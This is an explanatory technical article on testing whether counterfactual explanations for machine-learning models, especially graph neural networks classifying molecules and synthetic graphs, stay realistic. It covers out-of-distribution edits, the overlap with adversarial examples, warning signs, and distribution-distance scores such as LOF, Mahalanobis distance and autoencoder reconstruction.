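# Testing whether counterfactual explanations are realistic: distribution distance, graph data and out-of-distribution edits

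## What a counterfactual explanation is and why it should resemble real data

A counterfactual explanation shows how an input to a machine-learning model would have to differ for the model to give another prediction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the idea as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In their first example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000, but would have approved it if the applicant had earned £45,000. The applicant learns what the decision depended on without needing to understand the model, and can use this to contest the refusal or prepare a better application. The changed input, here the same application with a higher income, is the counterfactual. The method that finds it is the explainer, which is separate from the model that made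 the decision.

The same idea applies to molecules. A nitro group (one nitrogen atom and two oxygens) attached to a benzene ring often makes a substance mutagenic, meaning it causes genetic mutations. Bechtoldt and Bender (2026), in *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, trained a classifier that predicted 94.6% of the 669 molecules with this feature to be mutagenic, then generated counterfactuals for some of them. In one, the nitro group moved from the ring to a position outside any aromatic ring. In another, a group of one sulphur and two oxygen atoms replaced it. Both edits changed the prediction to non-mutagenic and left the molecule's backbone unchanged. A chemist can take this as a hypothesis that the model's prediction depends on the nitro group being attached to the ring.

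Both examples depend on a changed input that could exist. People do earn £45,000, and chemists do attach nitro groups in other places. The usual definition of a counterfactual does not guarantee that the changed input is possible.

### The standard formulation

Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the original input, $x'$ for a candidate replacement and $d$ for a measure of how far apart two inputs lie. The counterfactual is the $x'$ that solves

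$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x).$$

The condition requires the prediction to change, and the minimisation keeps the edit small. A small edit is easier to read and makes readers less likely to mistake irrelevant features for causes. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives the example of a rejected applicant who is shown a successful application in which the gender has also changed. If gender played no part in the decision, a closer counterfactual exists with the gender unchanged, and the more distant one would mislead the applicant.

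Wachter and colleagues solved a softened version of the problem by minimising $\lambda (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$, where $y'$ is the output the user would like to see. The first term penalises missing that output, and the second penalises distance from the original input $x$. They solved for $x'$, then repeatedly raised $\lambda$ and solved again until the output was close enough to $y'$. Because this search can get stuck in a poor solution, they ran it from several random starting points. The different end points can serve as alternative explanations of one decision. Some explainers fail to change the prediction for many inputs. An explainer's flip rate is the share of inputs for which it does change the prediction.

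### Graphs and graph neural networks

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a social network, the nodes are people and the edges are friendships; in a molecule, they are atoms and bonds. The adjacency matrix $A$ records the connections, with $A_{ij} = 1$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and $A_{ij} = 0$ otherwise. A second matrix records the type of each node. Molecules also need edge types, because a single and a double bond between the same two atoms make different substances. In the mutagenicity data that Bechtoldt and Bender prepared, every atom has one of 13 types, and every pair of atoms falls into one of five classes: no bond, single, double, triple or aromatic. A plain adjacency matrix does not distinguish between the four types of bond, and many graph explainers work only on this matrix.

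A graph neural network (GNN) classifies a graph in rounds. Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs*, give the general scheme. Each node $i$ starts with a vector $h_i^{(0)}$ of its own features, such as its atom type. In round $l$ the network combines the vectors of the node's neighbours $\mathcal{N}_i$ and uses the result to update the node's vector:

$$h_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{UP}\Big(h_i^{(l-1)},\ \mathrm{AGG}\big(\{h_j^{(l-1)} : j \in \mathcal{N}_i\}\big)\Big).$$

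AGG can be as simple as a sum, and UP usually contains learned weights. After three rounds, an atom's vector reflects everything within three bonds of it. A readout step then adds or averages the node vectors into one vector for the whole graph, and a final layer uses it to compute the class probabilities. Deleting a bond first changes the neighbourhoods of the two atoms it joined, and the effect spreads outwards with each round. The three-layer classifier of Bechtoldt and Bender works this way and correctly classifies 80.6% of the mutagenicity molecules held out from its training.

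Counterfactuals are harder to find for graphs than for loan applications. An applicant's income can change by one pound at a time, but a bond in a molecule is either present or absent. A molecule of 30 atoms has 435 pairs of atoms, so there are 435 ways to add or remove one bond and 94,395 ways to change two. Many of these edits produce molecules that cannot exist, because each kind of atom forms only a limited number of bonds.

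### The data behind most experiments

Research on graph counterfactuals often uses the same few datasets. Some contain real molecules. Others are synthetic, made by a program that generates a base graph and adds a small pattern, called a motif, which determines the correct label.

| Dataset | What a graph represents | What the label records | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | a molecule | whether it causes mutations in *Salmonella* bacteria | 4,337 graphs |
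| BBBP | a molecule | whether it passes from the blood into the brain | 2,039 graphs |
| NCI1 | a molecule | whether it inhibits the growth of lung cancer cells | 4,110 graphs |
| ZINC-250k | a drug-like molecule | calculated chemical properties, not a class | about 250,000 graphs |
| BA-3Motif | a random base graph with one motif | whether the motif is a cycle, a grid or a house | 3,000 graphs |
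| Tree-Cycle | a tree with cycles attached | for each node, whether it belongs to a cycle | one graph of 871 nodes |

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *D4Explainer*, used all of these except ZINC-250k, and *MPGE* (2026) still uses Mutagenicity and BBBP. Chen and colleagues call the Mutagenicity set "Mutag", but MUTAG is also the name of an older collection of only 188 molecules. Two results on "Mutagenicity" may also concern somewhat different molecules, because researchers prepare the set differently. Bechtoldt and Bender, for example, removed molecules with more than 50 atoms and those with rare atom types, which left 3,961 graphs.

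In the synthetic datasets, the experimenter knows what should change the label, but nearly any edge is allowed because there are no rules comparable to the laws of chemistry. In molecules, the motif behind a label is often uncertain, but an impossible edit is easy to recognise.

### Why the same formula describes adversarial examples

Researchers who study the security of neural networks already knew the standard formulation under another name, the adversarial example. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term and reported that an imperceptible change to an image could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples as inputs with small, deliberately worst-case changes that lead a network to give a wrong answer with high confidence. The usual illustration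 is an altered picture that still looks like a panda but that the network classifies as another animal.

An attacker can find such an input by looking for the smallest change to $x$ that alters $f(x)$, which is also the standard formulation of a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged the overlap and called the adversarial change "a counterfactual by a different name". *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods from the two fields are equivalent and derives upper bounds on the distance between their solutions.

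Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals differ from adversarial examples mainly because an adversarial example must be misclassified. An adversarial example is close to the original input but receives a different, incorrect prediction. A counterfactual is the nearest input that receives a different prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. For example, a perfect classifier of handwritten digits would have no adversarial examples because it never errs, but for any 3 there would still be a counterfactual, such as the nearest image that it classifies as a 9.

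The standard formulation contains no term for the correct label, so it returns both kinds of input without distinguishing them. In a graph experiment in *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026), the explainer could delete at most one edge from each mutagenic molecule, and one deletion was enough to change every prediction. This is the smallest possible edit if distance means the number of edited edges. But if the deleted edge were the bond between the ring and the nitro group, the result would be two disconnected fragments, which no chemist would accept as a non-mutagenic version of the molecule.

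Other authors separate the two by purpose. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review, adversarial research aims at changes that nobody notices and rarely considers whether the result lies among real data. Freiesleben objects that purpose cannot define the difference because purposes vary, and an attacker may well want a realistic input. The objection seems right about the definition, but the correct label helps little in practice with molecules. Finding the label of a newly edited molecule requires a laboratory test, whereas anyone with the dataset can compare the molecule with real ones.

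### In-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs

Let $q$ be the probability distribution of the process that produced the real data. An input is in-distribution if it is a plausible draw from that process, and out-of-distribution if it is not. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, follow earlier work by Artelt and Hammer and add plausibility to the standard formulation as a second condition:

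$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \neq f(x) \ \text{ and } \ q_{y'}(x') \geq \varepsilon.$$

Here $y'$ is the target class, $q_{y'}$ is the distribution of real inputs in that class, and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold. The counterfactual of a mutagenic molecule must then be plausible as a non-mutagenic molecule, which is stricter than being plausible as a molecule of any kind. Because $q$ is unknown, researchers test realism indirectly, by comparing counterfactuals with a finite sample of real inputs drawn from it.

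"Out-of-distribution" and "adversarial" mean different things. Freiesleben reviews competing explanations of adversarial examples. In some, they lie in improbable regions of the data or slightly outside it. In another, they arise from features that predict the label but that people do not use. Bechtoldt and Bender add that a classifier's output can also vary for spurious reasons among realistic graphs. A counterfactual can therefore look ordinary and still exploit a flaw in the model, and a test of realism will not detect this.

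### Nearness, resemblance and hard rules

It is easy to confuse whether a counterfactual is near its input, whether it resembles real data, and whether it obeys the hard rules of its domain. Nearness depends on the one input the counterfactual came from, while resemblance depends on the whole population of real inputs. Hard rules, such as the number of bonds a carbon atom can form, apply to the counterfactual on its own, and a graph that obeys them is rule-valid.

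Nitrobenzene, a benzene ring with one nitro group, has 14 atoms and 14 bonds. A counterfactual might add a bond between the nitrogen and the carbon on the opposite side of the ring, changing the classifier's prediction to "non-mutagenic". The modification ratio, which is the number of edges added and deleted divided by the number in the original graph, is 1/14, or about 0.07, so by this measure the counterfactual is very near its input. But the carbon already had four bonds: one to a hydrogen atom, one to a neighbour in the ring and a double bond, which counts as two, to the other neighbour. The new bond gives it five, which carbon does not form, so the graph is not rule-valid and resembles nothing in a collection of real compounds.

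Closeness to the original, obeying the rules of chemistry and resembling real data are separate properties of a counterfactual. A molecule from the dataset with the opposite prediction resembles real data and obeys every rule, even if it is very different from the original. A long chain of fused three-membered rings might respect every limit on bonds and still look like nothing in the data.

Wachter and colleagues got impossible counterfactuals with ordinary tabular data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, and asked what would have to change for a student to receive an average prediction. The dataset codes race as 0 or 1. For one student, the nearest counterfactual kept the exam score, lowered the grade-point average from 3.1 to 3.0 and set race to 0.3. When they forced race to be 0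 or 1, the search instead produced grade-point averages of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another, on a scale that ends at about 4. Dividing each squared difference by the spread of its variable brought the grade-point averages back into a normal range but did not prevent fractional values for race.

Atoms can have the same problem. Bechtoldt and Bender found that one method, UCExplainer, returned atoms with several types at once, as if an atom could be part carbon and part nitrogen. It kept every edge, so it got a perfect score for preserving edges. They attributed that score to inputs of a kind absent from the classifier's training data.

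### Two reasons to want realistic counterfactuals

The first reason is that a model's output on unfamiliar inputs is a poor guide to how it makes predictions on familiar ones. Freiesleben explains why the nearest input with a different prediction is likely to lie where the model had no training examples and has to extrapolate. With images, for example, the training data occupy a tiny part of a vast space of possible inputs, there are few classes, and training examples from different classes lie far apart. Chen and colleagues describe such a case in Tree-Cycle, where the model may predict "cycle" with high probability after an explainer removes the edges around a tree node, although no cycle has appeared.

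The flip is still a fact about the model, and a developer looking for weaknesses may even prefer it. But it does not show how the model identifies a cycle, which was the purpose of the explanation.

The second reason is that people need to be able to use the explanation. An applicant can't act on a negative grade-point average, and a laboratory can't make a molecule whose carbon has five bonds. *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a usable counterfactual in drug development. A model predicts that the antibiotic cephalexin will not treat an infection, and the counterfactual is a related structure, amoxicillin, that would. This is useful because people can make and test amoxicillin.

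A realistic counterfactual is not necessarily good advice. *Explain it in the Same Way!* (2022) treats plausibility and actionability as separate requirements. A loan application from a younger applicant is plausible, for example, but it doesn't help someone who cannot become younger. In chemistry, Bechtoldt and Bender point out that many properties depend on the three-dimensional shapes a molecule adopts, which a graph of atoms and bonds does not record. Even a realistic edit that changes the prediction is a hypothesis about the substance that a chemist would still have to test.

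## Recognising edits that leave the data distribution

The standard formulation rewards changing the prediction and penalises every edit. Neither part depends on whether the edited graph resembles real data, so a search can do well on both and still produce a graph unlike anything in the training set.

### How the search drifts

De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Edge Deletion*, built an explainer called XPlore that searches in a typical way. Given an original graph $G$, it looks for an edited graph $G'$ that minimises

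$$L(G, G') = L_{\text{pred}}(G, G') + \beta\, L_{\text{dist}}(G, G').$$

$L_{\text{pred}}$ falls as the model's output moves away from the original prediction, and is zero once the prediction has changed. $L_{\text{dist}}$ measures the changes to edges and node features, and $\beta$ sets how heavily they are penalised.

XPlore starts from the original adjacency matrix but lets the entries vary continuously. In each round, it converts every entry to "edge" or "no edge" and runs the model on the resulting graph. It then calculates how strongly an edge between each pair of nodes would affect the prediction, and shifts the entries in the direction that lowers the loss. In principle, an edge appears or disappears when its effect on the prediction outweighs $\beta$. After 50 rounds, XPlore returns the graph closest to the original among those with a different prediction.

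By default, every edge carries the same penalty. Closing an ordinary six-membered ring incurs the same penalty as joining two hydrogen atoms that each already have a bond. Users can lower the penalty for chosen edges, but they have to know beforehand which ones are plausible.

The drift can begin with the first edit. If that edit produces a slightly unfamiliar graph, the next round measures the effect of further edits on that graph. No training example has constrained the model's output on such graphs, so the output may change sharply for reasons unrelated to the real classes. The search chooses the edit that changes the output most, and each round can take the graph further from the data.

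There are also far more unrealistic edits than realistic ones. Suppose that five of the 435 possible single edits to a 30-atom molecule give a realistic molecule of the other class, and that the model's prediction changes spuriously for a tenth of the remaining 430. There are then 43 spurious counterfactuals and only five genuine ones, all at the same edit distance.

A larger penalty on edits does not solve this. For the continuous version of the problem, De Sanctis and colleagues show that the total change at the minimum is at most $\Delta/\beta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest possible fall in $L_{\text{pred}}$. Raising $\beta$ therefore keeps the counterfactual near its input, but all 48 edits in the illustration are equally near the input. *GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of graph explainers, makes the same criticism of the field, that explainers look for the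 shortest path of edits to a new prediction without checking whether the edits are feasible.

### Breaking one motif without building another

Many explainers can only delete edges, and according to *ATEX-CF* (2026), such methods still dominate research on counterfactuals. This restriction can come from how an explainer represents edits. CF-GNNExplainer, a common baseline, multiplies each entry $A_{ij}$ of the adjacency matrix by a number $P_{ij}$ that the search adjusts. Where there is no edge, $A_{ij} = 0$, so the product is 0 for any $P_{ij}$ and the search cannot add an edge.

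Deletion can still give a genuine counterfactual if the original graph already contains the other class's motif. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) used the BA-2Motifs dataset, in which each graph contains either a five-node cycle or a "house", a square with a triangular roof. A house has five nodes and six edges, and deleting the edge shared by the square and the roof leaves a five-node cycle.

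Turning the cycle into a house requires an extra edge. An explainer that cannot add edges can only break the cycle, which leaves a graph with neither motif. The classifier has no "neither" option, because its class probabilities must sum to one. If breaking the cycle lowers the probability of "cycle" far enough, the prediction becomes "house" by default.

In Chen and colleagues' Tree-Cycle example, CF-GNNExplainer deleted edges, after which the model can predict "cycle" for a tree node even though there is no cycle. They attribute the new prediction to the edited graph being unfamiliar to the model. Their own explainer, D4Explainer, which uses a generative model and can add edges, completed a real cycle instead.

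De Sanctis and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale, with 5,000 separate graphs that either contained cycles or did not. Their classifier labelled every test graph correctly. CF-GNNExplainer changed the prediction for 50.04% of the graphs, all of them trees. Deleting edges cannot create a cycle in a tree, so the classifier was wrong about these edited graphs despite its perfect accuracy on the unedited ones. CF-GNNExplainer failed on the graphs with cycles, where deletion could have given a genuine explanation by breaking the cycles.

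These counterfactuals seem to have involved extreme edits. CF², another explainer that only deletes edges, had the same flip rate and changed 49.1% of the structural elements in every graph. A tree with 28 nodes, the average size in this dataset, has 27 edges, which are 49.1% of its 55 nodes and edges. If nodes and edges both count as structural elements, CF² deleted every edge, and the classifier predicted "cycle" for 28 unconnected nodes. D4Explainer had the same ratio in these runs, so an explainer that can add edges apparently won't always use them to build the missing motif.

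### Why larger edits are not a remedy

Chen and colleagues describe a trade-off when an explainer edits a graph to change a model's prediction. Drastic edits change the prediction easily, but the resulting graph can be far from both the original and real data.

Giving more weight to changing the prediction does not always improve the flip rate. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Generating In-Distribution Counterfactual Explanation for Graph Neural Networks*, varied this weight in their explainer from 0.001 to 0.5. A larger weight improved the flip rate on Tree-Cycle, as expected, but the results on BA-2Motifs did not follow this pattern. The researchers suspect that too large a weight led to aggressive edits, which took the graphs outside the distribution and produced worse explanations.

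Bechtoldt and Bender (2025), in *Graph Diffusion Counterfactual Explanation*, measured the drawbacks of larger edits to molecules. Their explainer uses a diffusion model, which learns to generate realistic graphs from random noise. It first randomly changes some of the input's atom and bond types over a chosen number of steps, called the noise level. It then runs the diffusion model for the same number of steps to remove the noise, while steering the result towards a target. Raising the noise level erases more of the input, until most of it is gone.

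The target property was logP, which describes how readily a substance dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, rather than in water. Bechtoldt and Bender took 200 molecules from ZINC-250k whose logP lay outside 1.7 to 3.8, a range considered desirable for drugs. They generated ten counterfactuals per molecule at noise levels of 10, 50 and 100, aiming for a logP inside the range. For comparison, the method FreeGress generated molecules for the same target without having to stay close to an input.

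RDKit, a chemistry software package, checked whether each result obeyed the rules of valence. The similarity score compares the small substructures in two molecules and equals 1 when these substructures match completely.

| Noise level | Chemically valid | On target, among valid results | Valid and on target | Similarity to input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
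| 100 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| FreeGress (no input to preserve) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

With more noise, the proportion of usable results fell from 19% to 8%. This proportion, shown in the fourth column, is the share of valid molecules multiplied by target success. Target success alone rose from 0.32 to 0.50, but it leaves out the invalid molecules.

Distance from the input does not in itself make a molecule unrealistic, since FreeGress produced molecules almost unrelated to the inputs and had the highest validity of all. Bechtoldt and Bender's explanation for the fall in validity, that larger changes risk breaking chemical rules, is therefore incomplete. The difficulty seems to be changing a molecule substantially while keeping part of it.

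### Why small edits are not automatically realistic

Bechtoldt and Bender's other experiment shows why choosing the lowest possible noise level can fail, although the ZINC-250k results might suggest doing so. They used eight-node planar graphs, which can be drawn on paper without any edges crossing. The explainer had to produce a graph with one edge fewer than the input. A result counted as valid if it was planar and connected, meaning every node could be reached from every other.

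This task should be easy because almost every input has a correct answer that requires deleting only one edge. Deleting an edge never makes a planar graph non-planar, and the graph stays connected unless that edge was the only link between two parts.

| Noise level | Planar and connected | On target, among valid results | Mean edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 2.54 |
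| 10 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 2.43 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 2.13 |
| 200 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 3.95 |
| FreeGress | 0.78 | 1.00 | 4.13 |

The lowest noise level, 1, gave the smallest edits and by far the lowest validity, 0.14. A likely reason is that the diffusion model has only one step to change the graph at that level and none left to repair a bad change. Validity peaked at 0.91 at a noise level of 50, where the average edit was still small. The ZINC-250k experiment started at level 10, so it does not show whether validity would also drop sharply below that level for molecules.

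Both experiments used properties that can be calculated from the graph itself, logP and the number of edges, so neither involved a classifier that could misclassify an edited graph. The invalid graphs came from the generator alone.

Villia and colleagues provide evidence that small edits can also mislead a classifier. As a baseline, they tried combinations of up to two deletions and two additions on each graph until the prediction changed. On BA-2Motifs, a single edit changed the prediction for every graph, but only 60% of these edits touched the cycle or the house. In a variant with a third class for incomplete motifs, 24% of the edits did.

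The other edits changed the prediction without touching the motif, the part of the graph that determines the label. They also produced unrealistic graphs. BA-2Motifs graphs have 25 nodes and on average about 25.5 edges, which is just enough to connect all the nodes and complete one motif, so the rest of the graph contains no cycles. A single edit outside the motif must either cut the graph in two or create an additional cycle, and no real graph in the dataset has either feature.

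### One added bond

Acetone, a common solvent, shows how the penalty on edits can favour an impossible molecule. It has a chain of three carbon atoms. The middle carbon has a double bond to an oxygen atom, and each end carbon has three hydrogen atoms. This makes ten atoms and nine bonds.

Suppose an explainer adds a single bond between the two end carbons, closing the chain into a triangle. The modification ratio is only 1/9, or about 0.11. But each end carbon already had four bonds, three to hydrogen and one to the middle carbon, and now has five, so RDKit would reject the molecule.

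A graph neural network has no such check. In a network that adds up the vectors of neighbouring atoms, an end carbon received the sum of one carbon vector and three hydrogen vectors before the edit. The edit adds a second carbon vector to that sum. The network processes the new sum like any other, although no carbon atom in its training data had five neighbours.

The same problem affects every bond the explainer could add, because every atom in acetone already has its full number of bonds. Of the molecule's 45 pairs of atoms, 36 are unbonded. Closing the triangle correctly also requires removing one hydrogen from each end carbon, which makes two deletions and one addition. If every edge change counts equally, the possible molecule is three times as far from acetone as the impossible one.

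The result also depends on how the dataset represents molecules. Many datasets leave out hydrogen atoms, and chemistry software fills them in afterwards. Acetone then has four atoms and three bonds, and the same added bond gives cyclopropanone, a real but very reactive compound. Cyclopropanone passes the valence check, but a collection of drug-like molecules probably contains little like it.

General-purpose explainers do not encode these rules. De Sanctis and colleagues illustrate XPlore with an edit that respects valence, but acknowledge that its edits may not do so in practice because the method is domain-independent.

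### Warning signs

Some unrealistic counterfactuals are easy to recognise without calculating a distribution distance, such as graphs that have split into disconnected fragments. Kosan and colleagues counted the connected counterfactuals and compared this with the number they would expect from the real test molecules. On Mutagenicity, they expected about 233 connected counterfactuals from the explainer RCExplainer and found 70. For CF², they expected about 207 and found none.

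RCExplainer deleted only about one edge per molecule. One deletion is often enough to disconnect a molecule, because any bond outside a ring is the only link between two parts of it. A few real entries in chemical datasets, such as salts, also consist of several pieces, so it is more useful to compare the share of fragmented counterfactuals with the share of fragmented graphs in the real data. On the much smaller MUTAG dataset, RCExplainer produced nine connected counterfactuals where Kosan and colleagues expected 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

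A modification ratio near or above 1 is another warning sign. Deleting every edge gives a ratio of exactly 1, and so does replacing half of the edges with new ones. In the comparison by Villia and colleagues, D4Explainer made an average of 36.7 edits to BA-2Motifs graphs with about 25.5 edges, a ratio of 1.44, although a single edit could change the prediction for each graph. GIST, an explainer based on style transfer, made 28 edits to BBBP molecules with about 25 bonds, a ratio of 1.10, but changed the prediction for only 38% of them.

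A result with a high ratio can still be realistic, since a completely different molecule from the dataset would also have a high ratio. But little of the original graph may be left to compare with, and the counterfactual no longer isolates what the prediction depended on. The acetone example shows that a result with a low ratio can be unrealistic.

The third sign is high confidence in the new class when the graph lacks that class's motif. For Tree-Cycle, you can check this by counting the graph's independent cycles, which equal its edges minus its nodes plus its connected components. If the count is zero, the graph has no cycle, however confident the model is. The 28 unconnected nodes give 0 − 28 + 28 = 0.

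On other synthetic datasets, one can check whether the edits touch the motif. RSGG-CE, another generative explainer, changed every prediction on a four-class version of the motif dataset and lowered the probability of the original class by 0.80 on average, but only 27% of its edits touched the motif. Villia and colleagues conclude that the quality of the edits should not be overlooked when the flip rate is high.

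For molecules, a chemist can search the counterfactual for substructures known to produce the predicted property. Their absence is weaker evidence than a missing cycle, because the classifier may rely on a pattern chemists have not identified, and a class such as "non-mutagenic" may have no motif of its own.

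## Choosing what to score and which data to compare it with

Checking for disconnected fragments, high modification ratios and missing motifs catches only crude failures. A general test must score how far counterfactuals are from real data.

The meaning of such a score depends on whether one scores each counterfactual separately or compares the whole set with real data, and on which real inputs form the reference set.

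### Single counterfactuals or the whole set

Suppose explainer A produces 100 counterfactual molecules. Ninety-nine are at a distance of 0.1 from the nearest real molecule, and one, full of five-bonded carbons, is at a distance of 5. The average distance is (99 × 0.1 + 5)/100, or about 0.15. Explainer B's 100 molecules are all at a distance of 0.2. A has the better average even though only A produced an absurd molecule, and the other 99 don't help a chemist who receives that one.

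When each counterfactual is scored separately, also reporting the largest distance or the share of counterfactuals beyond some limit can reveal a few odd ones. A distribution distance scores the whole set at once, so one odd counterfactual in 100 hardly changes it, and the score doesn't identify which one was odd.

The opposite failure can be detected only by testing the whole set of counterfactuals together. If an explainer returns the same ordinary molecule for every input, each copy passes when tested alone, but the set has none of the variety of real data.

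Neither kind of score detects an explainer that does nothing. If it returns 100 inputs unchanged, the results are 100 real molecules, so they score as perfectly realistic. The flip rate reveals the problem because it is zero. But an explainer that makes tiny adversarial edits also returns near-copies of real inputs, and its flip rate can be 100%, so the flip rate can fail to detect it.

### Scores for a single counterfactual

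The simplest score is the average distance from a counterfactual $x'$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours $r_1, \dots, r_k$ in the reference set:

$$D_k(x') = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x', r_i).$$

With $k = 1$, a single odd entry in the dataset can make an odd counterfactual look normal, so a somewhat larger $k$ is safer. The reference set needs to exclude the original input, because otherwise the nearest neighbour is often that input, and the score then measures edit distance instead of realism.

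Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, used a variant called yNN, the share of the five nearest real inputs that have the desired label. On Adult, a census dataset with income as the label, the method of Wachter and colleagues scored only 0.058, so almost all the neighbours of its counterfactuals belonged to the original class. FACE, which moves from one real input to the next until it reaches one with the desired label, scored 0.612, since even a real input can have many neighbours from the other class. yNN ignores how far away the neighbours are, so a counterfactual far outside the data can still get a perfect score if its five nearest neighbours all have the desired label.

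A fixed distance can also mean different things in different places. A gap of 0.5 is large among tightly packed inputs and ordinary among scattered ones. The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing the density around $x'$ with the density around its neighbours:

$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(x') = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\rho_k(r_i)}{\rho_k(x')}.$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the local density, roughly one divided by the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours. The full definition also sets a lower limit on these distances, which keeps the ratio stable. If the neighbours lie about 0.1 from their own neighbours and the counterfactual lies 0.5 from them, the LOF is about 5. If the neighbours also lie 0.5 from their own neighbours, the LOF is about 1, which is normal.

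*ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) uses LOF as a hard limit and gives an infinite penalty to any candidate that fails it. It treats high scores as ordinary, the reverse of the formula above, so it is worth checking the sign before copying a threshold from a paper or software package.

The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how features vary together. For a reference set with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

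$$D_M(x') = \sqrt{(x'-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x'-\mu)}.$$

Suppose height and weight have a correlation of 0.9. Someone two standard deviations above average in both has a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.1 from the mean. Someone equally tall but two standard deviations below average in weight has a distance of 8.9. The Euclidean distance is 2.8 for both.

The same formula can also serve as an edit distance. *Enhancing Counterfactual Image Generation Using Mahalanobis Distance with Distribution Preferences* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier work that uses it between the counterfactual and its input to measure how unusual the change is. Williams and colleagues instead measured from a point on the line between the input and the mean of the data. When they replaced the usual distance with this version in four explainers on four datasets, yNN rose in all 16 comparisons, but the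 edits were generally larger.

Mahalanobis distance summarises the real inputs by their mean and covariance, which describe a single oval cloud. If the real inputs form a ring, its empty centre has a Mahalanobis distance of zero.

Density estimates can follow more complicated shapes. Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, obtain one by training a classifier on the real classes plus an extra class of random points, spread evenly over the input space. For an ideal classifier,

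$$\log\frac{P(k \mid x')}{P(\text{noise} \mid x')} = \log p(x' \mid k) + \text{constant},$$

where $p(x' \mid k)$ is the density of class $k$ at $x'$. If the training data contain as many noise points as members of class $k$, and the classifier gives 0.9 to class $k$ and 0.1 to noise, then members of the class are nine times as dense there as the noise.

To test whether the score is informative, Tan and colleagues trained seven types of classifier on the same data and measured how much the classifiers disagreed. On Adult, disagreement rose sharply as the estimated density fell. On HELOC, a credit dataset, the trend was the same but less smooth. This supports the concern that a model's output is arbitrary where data are scarce. The method is harder to apply to inputs with very many dimensions, and Tan and colleagues warn that noisy labels and very unequal class sizes weaken it. They also point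 out that some legitimate inputs are rare, so a low density does not prove that a counterfactual is impossible.

Another option is to measure how well an autoencoder reconstructs the counterfactual. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it, and it usually does this better for inputs like those in its training data. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, examined a score of this kind called IM1:

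$$\mathrm{IM1}(x') = \frac{\lVert x' - AE_{q}(x')\rVert^2}{\lVert x' - AE_{p}(x')\rVert^2 + \epsilon}.$$

$AE_q$ is an autoencoder trained on the target class, $AE_p$ is one trained on the original class, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A value below 1 means the counterfactual looks more like the target class than the original class. But some classes are easier to reconstruct than others, so scores for different target classes are not comparable. A related score, IM2, compares the target-class reconstruction with that of an autoencoder trained on all classes. Hvilshøj and colleagues found that IM2 gave an almost black image a better score than a legible 8, presumably because an image with little in it is easy to reconstruct.

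### Giving unfamiliar graphs less weight

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, applied reconstruction to graphs, but for a different type of explanation, which picks out the part of a graph that supposedly determined the prediction. The usual check is to delete everything else and see whether the prediction stays the same. But the remaining fragment may be unlike any graph in the training data. In their example, a molecule is mutagenic because of an amino group, yet the GNN still predicts "mutagenic" when given only a fragment with a carbon and a chlorine atom, so the wrong explanation would pass the check.

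Their method, OAR, keeps the selected part fixed and randomly adds and deletes edges elsewhere. If the selected part really determined the prediction, these changes should have little effect. Some of the altered graphs will be unrealistic, so OAR gives them less weight. For altered graphs $G'_1, \dots, G'_n$ and the originally predicted class $c$, it calculates

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\, f(G'_i)_c}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{L_{\text{recon}}(G'_i)},$$

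and compares the result with the model's original output for $c$. The loss $L_{\text{recon}}$ comes from a graph autoencoder trained on the dataset. It assigns each node a vector $z_i$, predicts an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ with probability $\sigma(z_i^{\top} z_j)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and incurs a high loss when the actual edges were improbable.

Suppose three altered graphs receive probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 for the original class, and their losses are 1, 1 and 5. The plain average is 0.63, which suggests that the selected part was not decisive. The weighted average is 0.83, because the third graph, which the autoencoder could not rebuild, counts a fifth as much as each of the other two.

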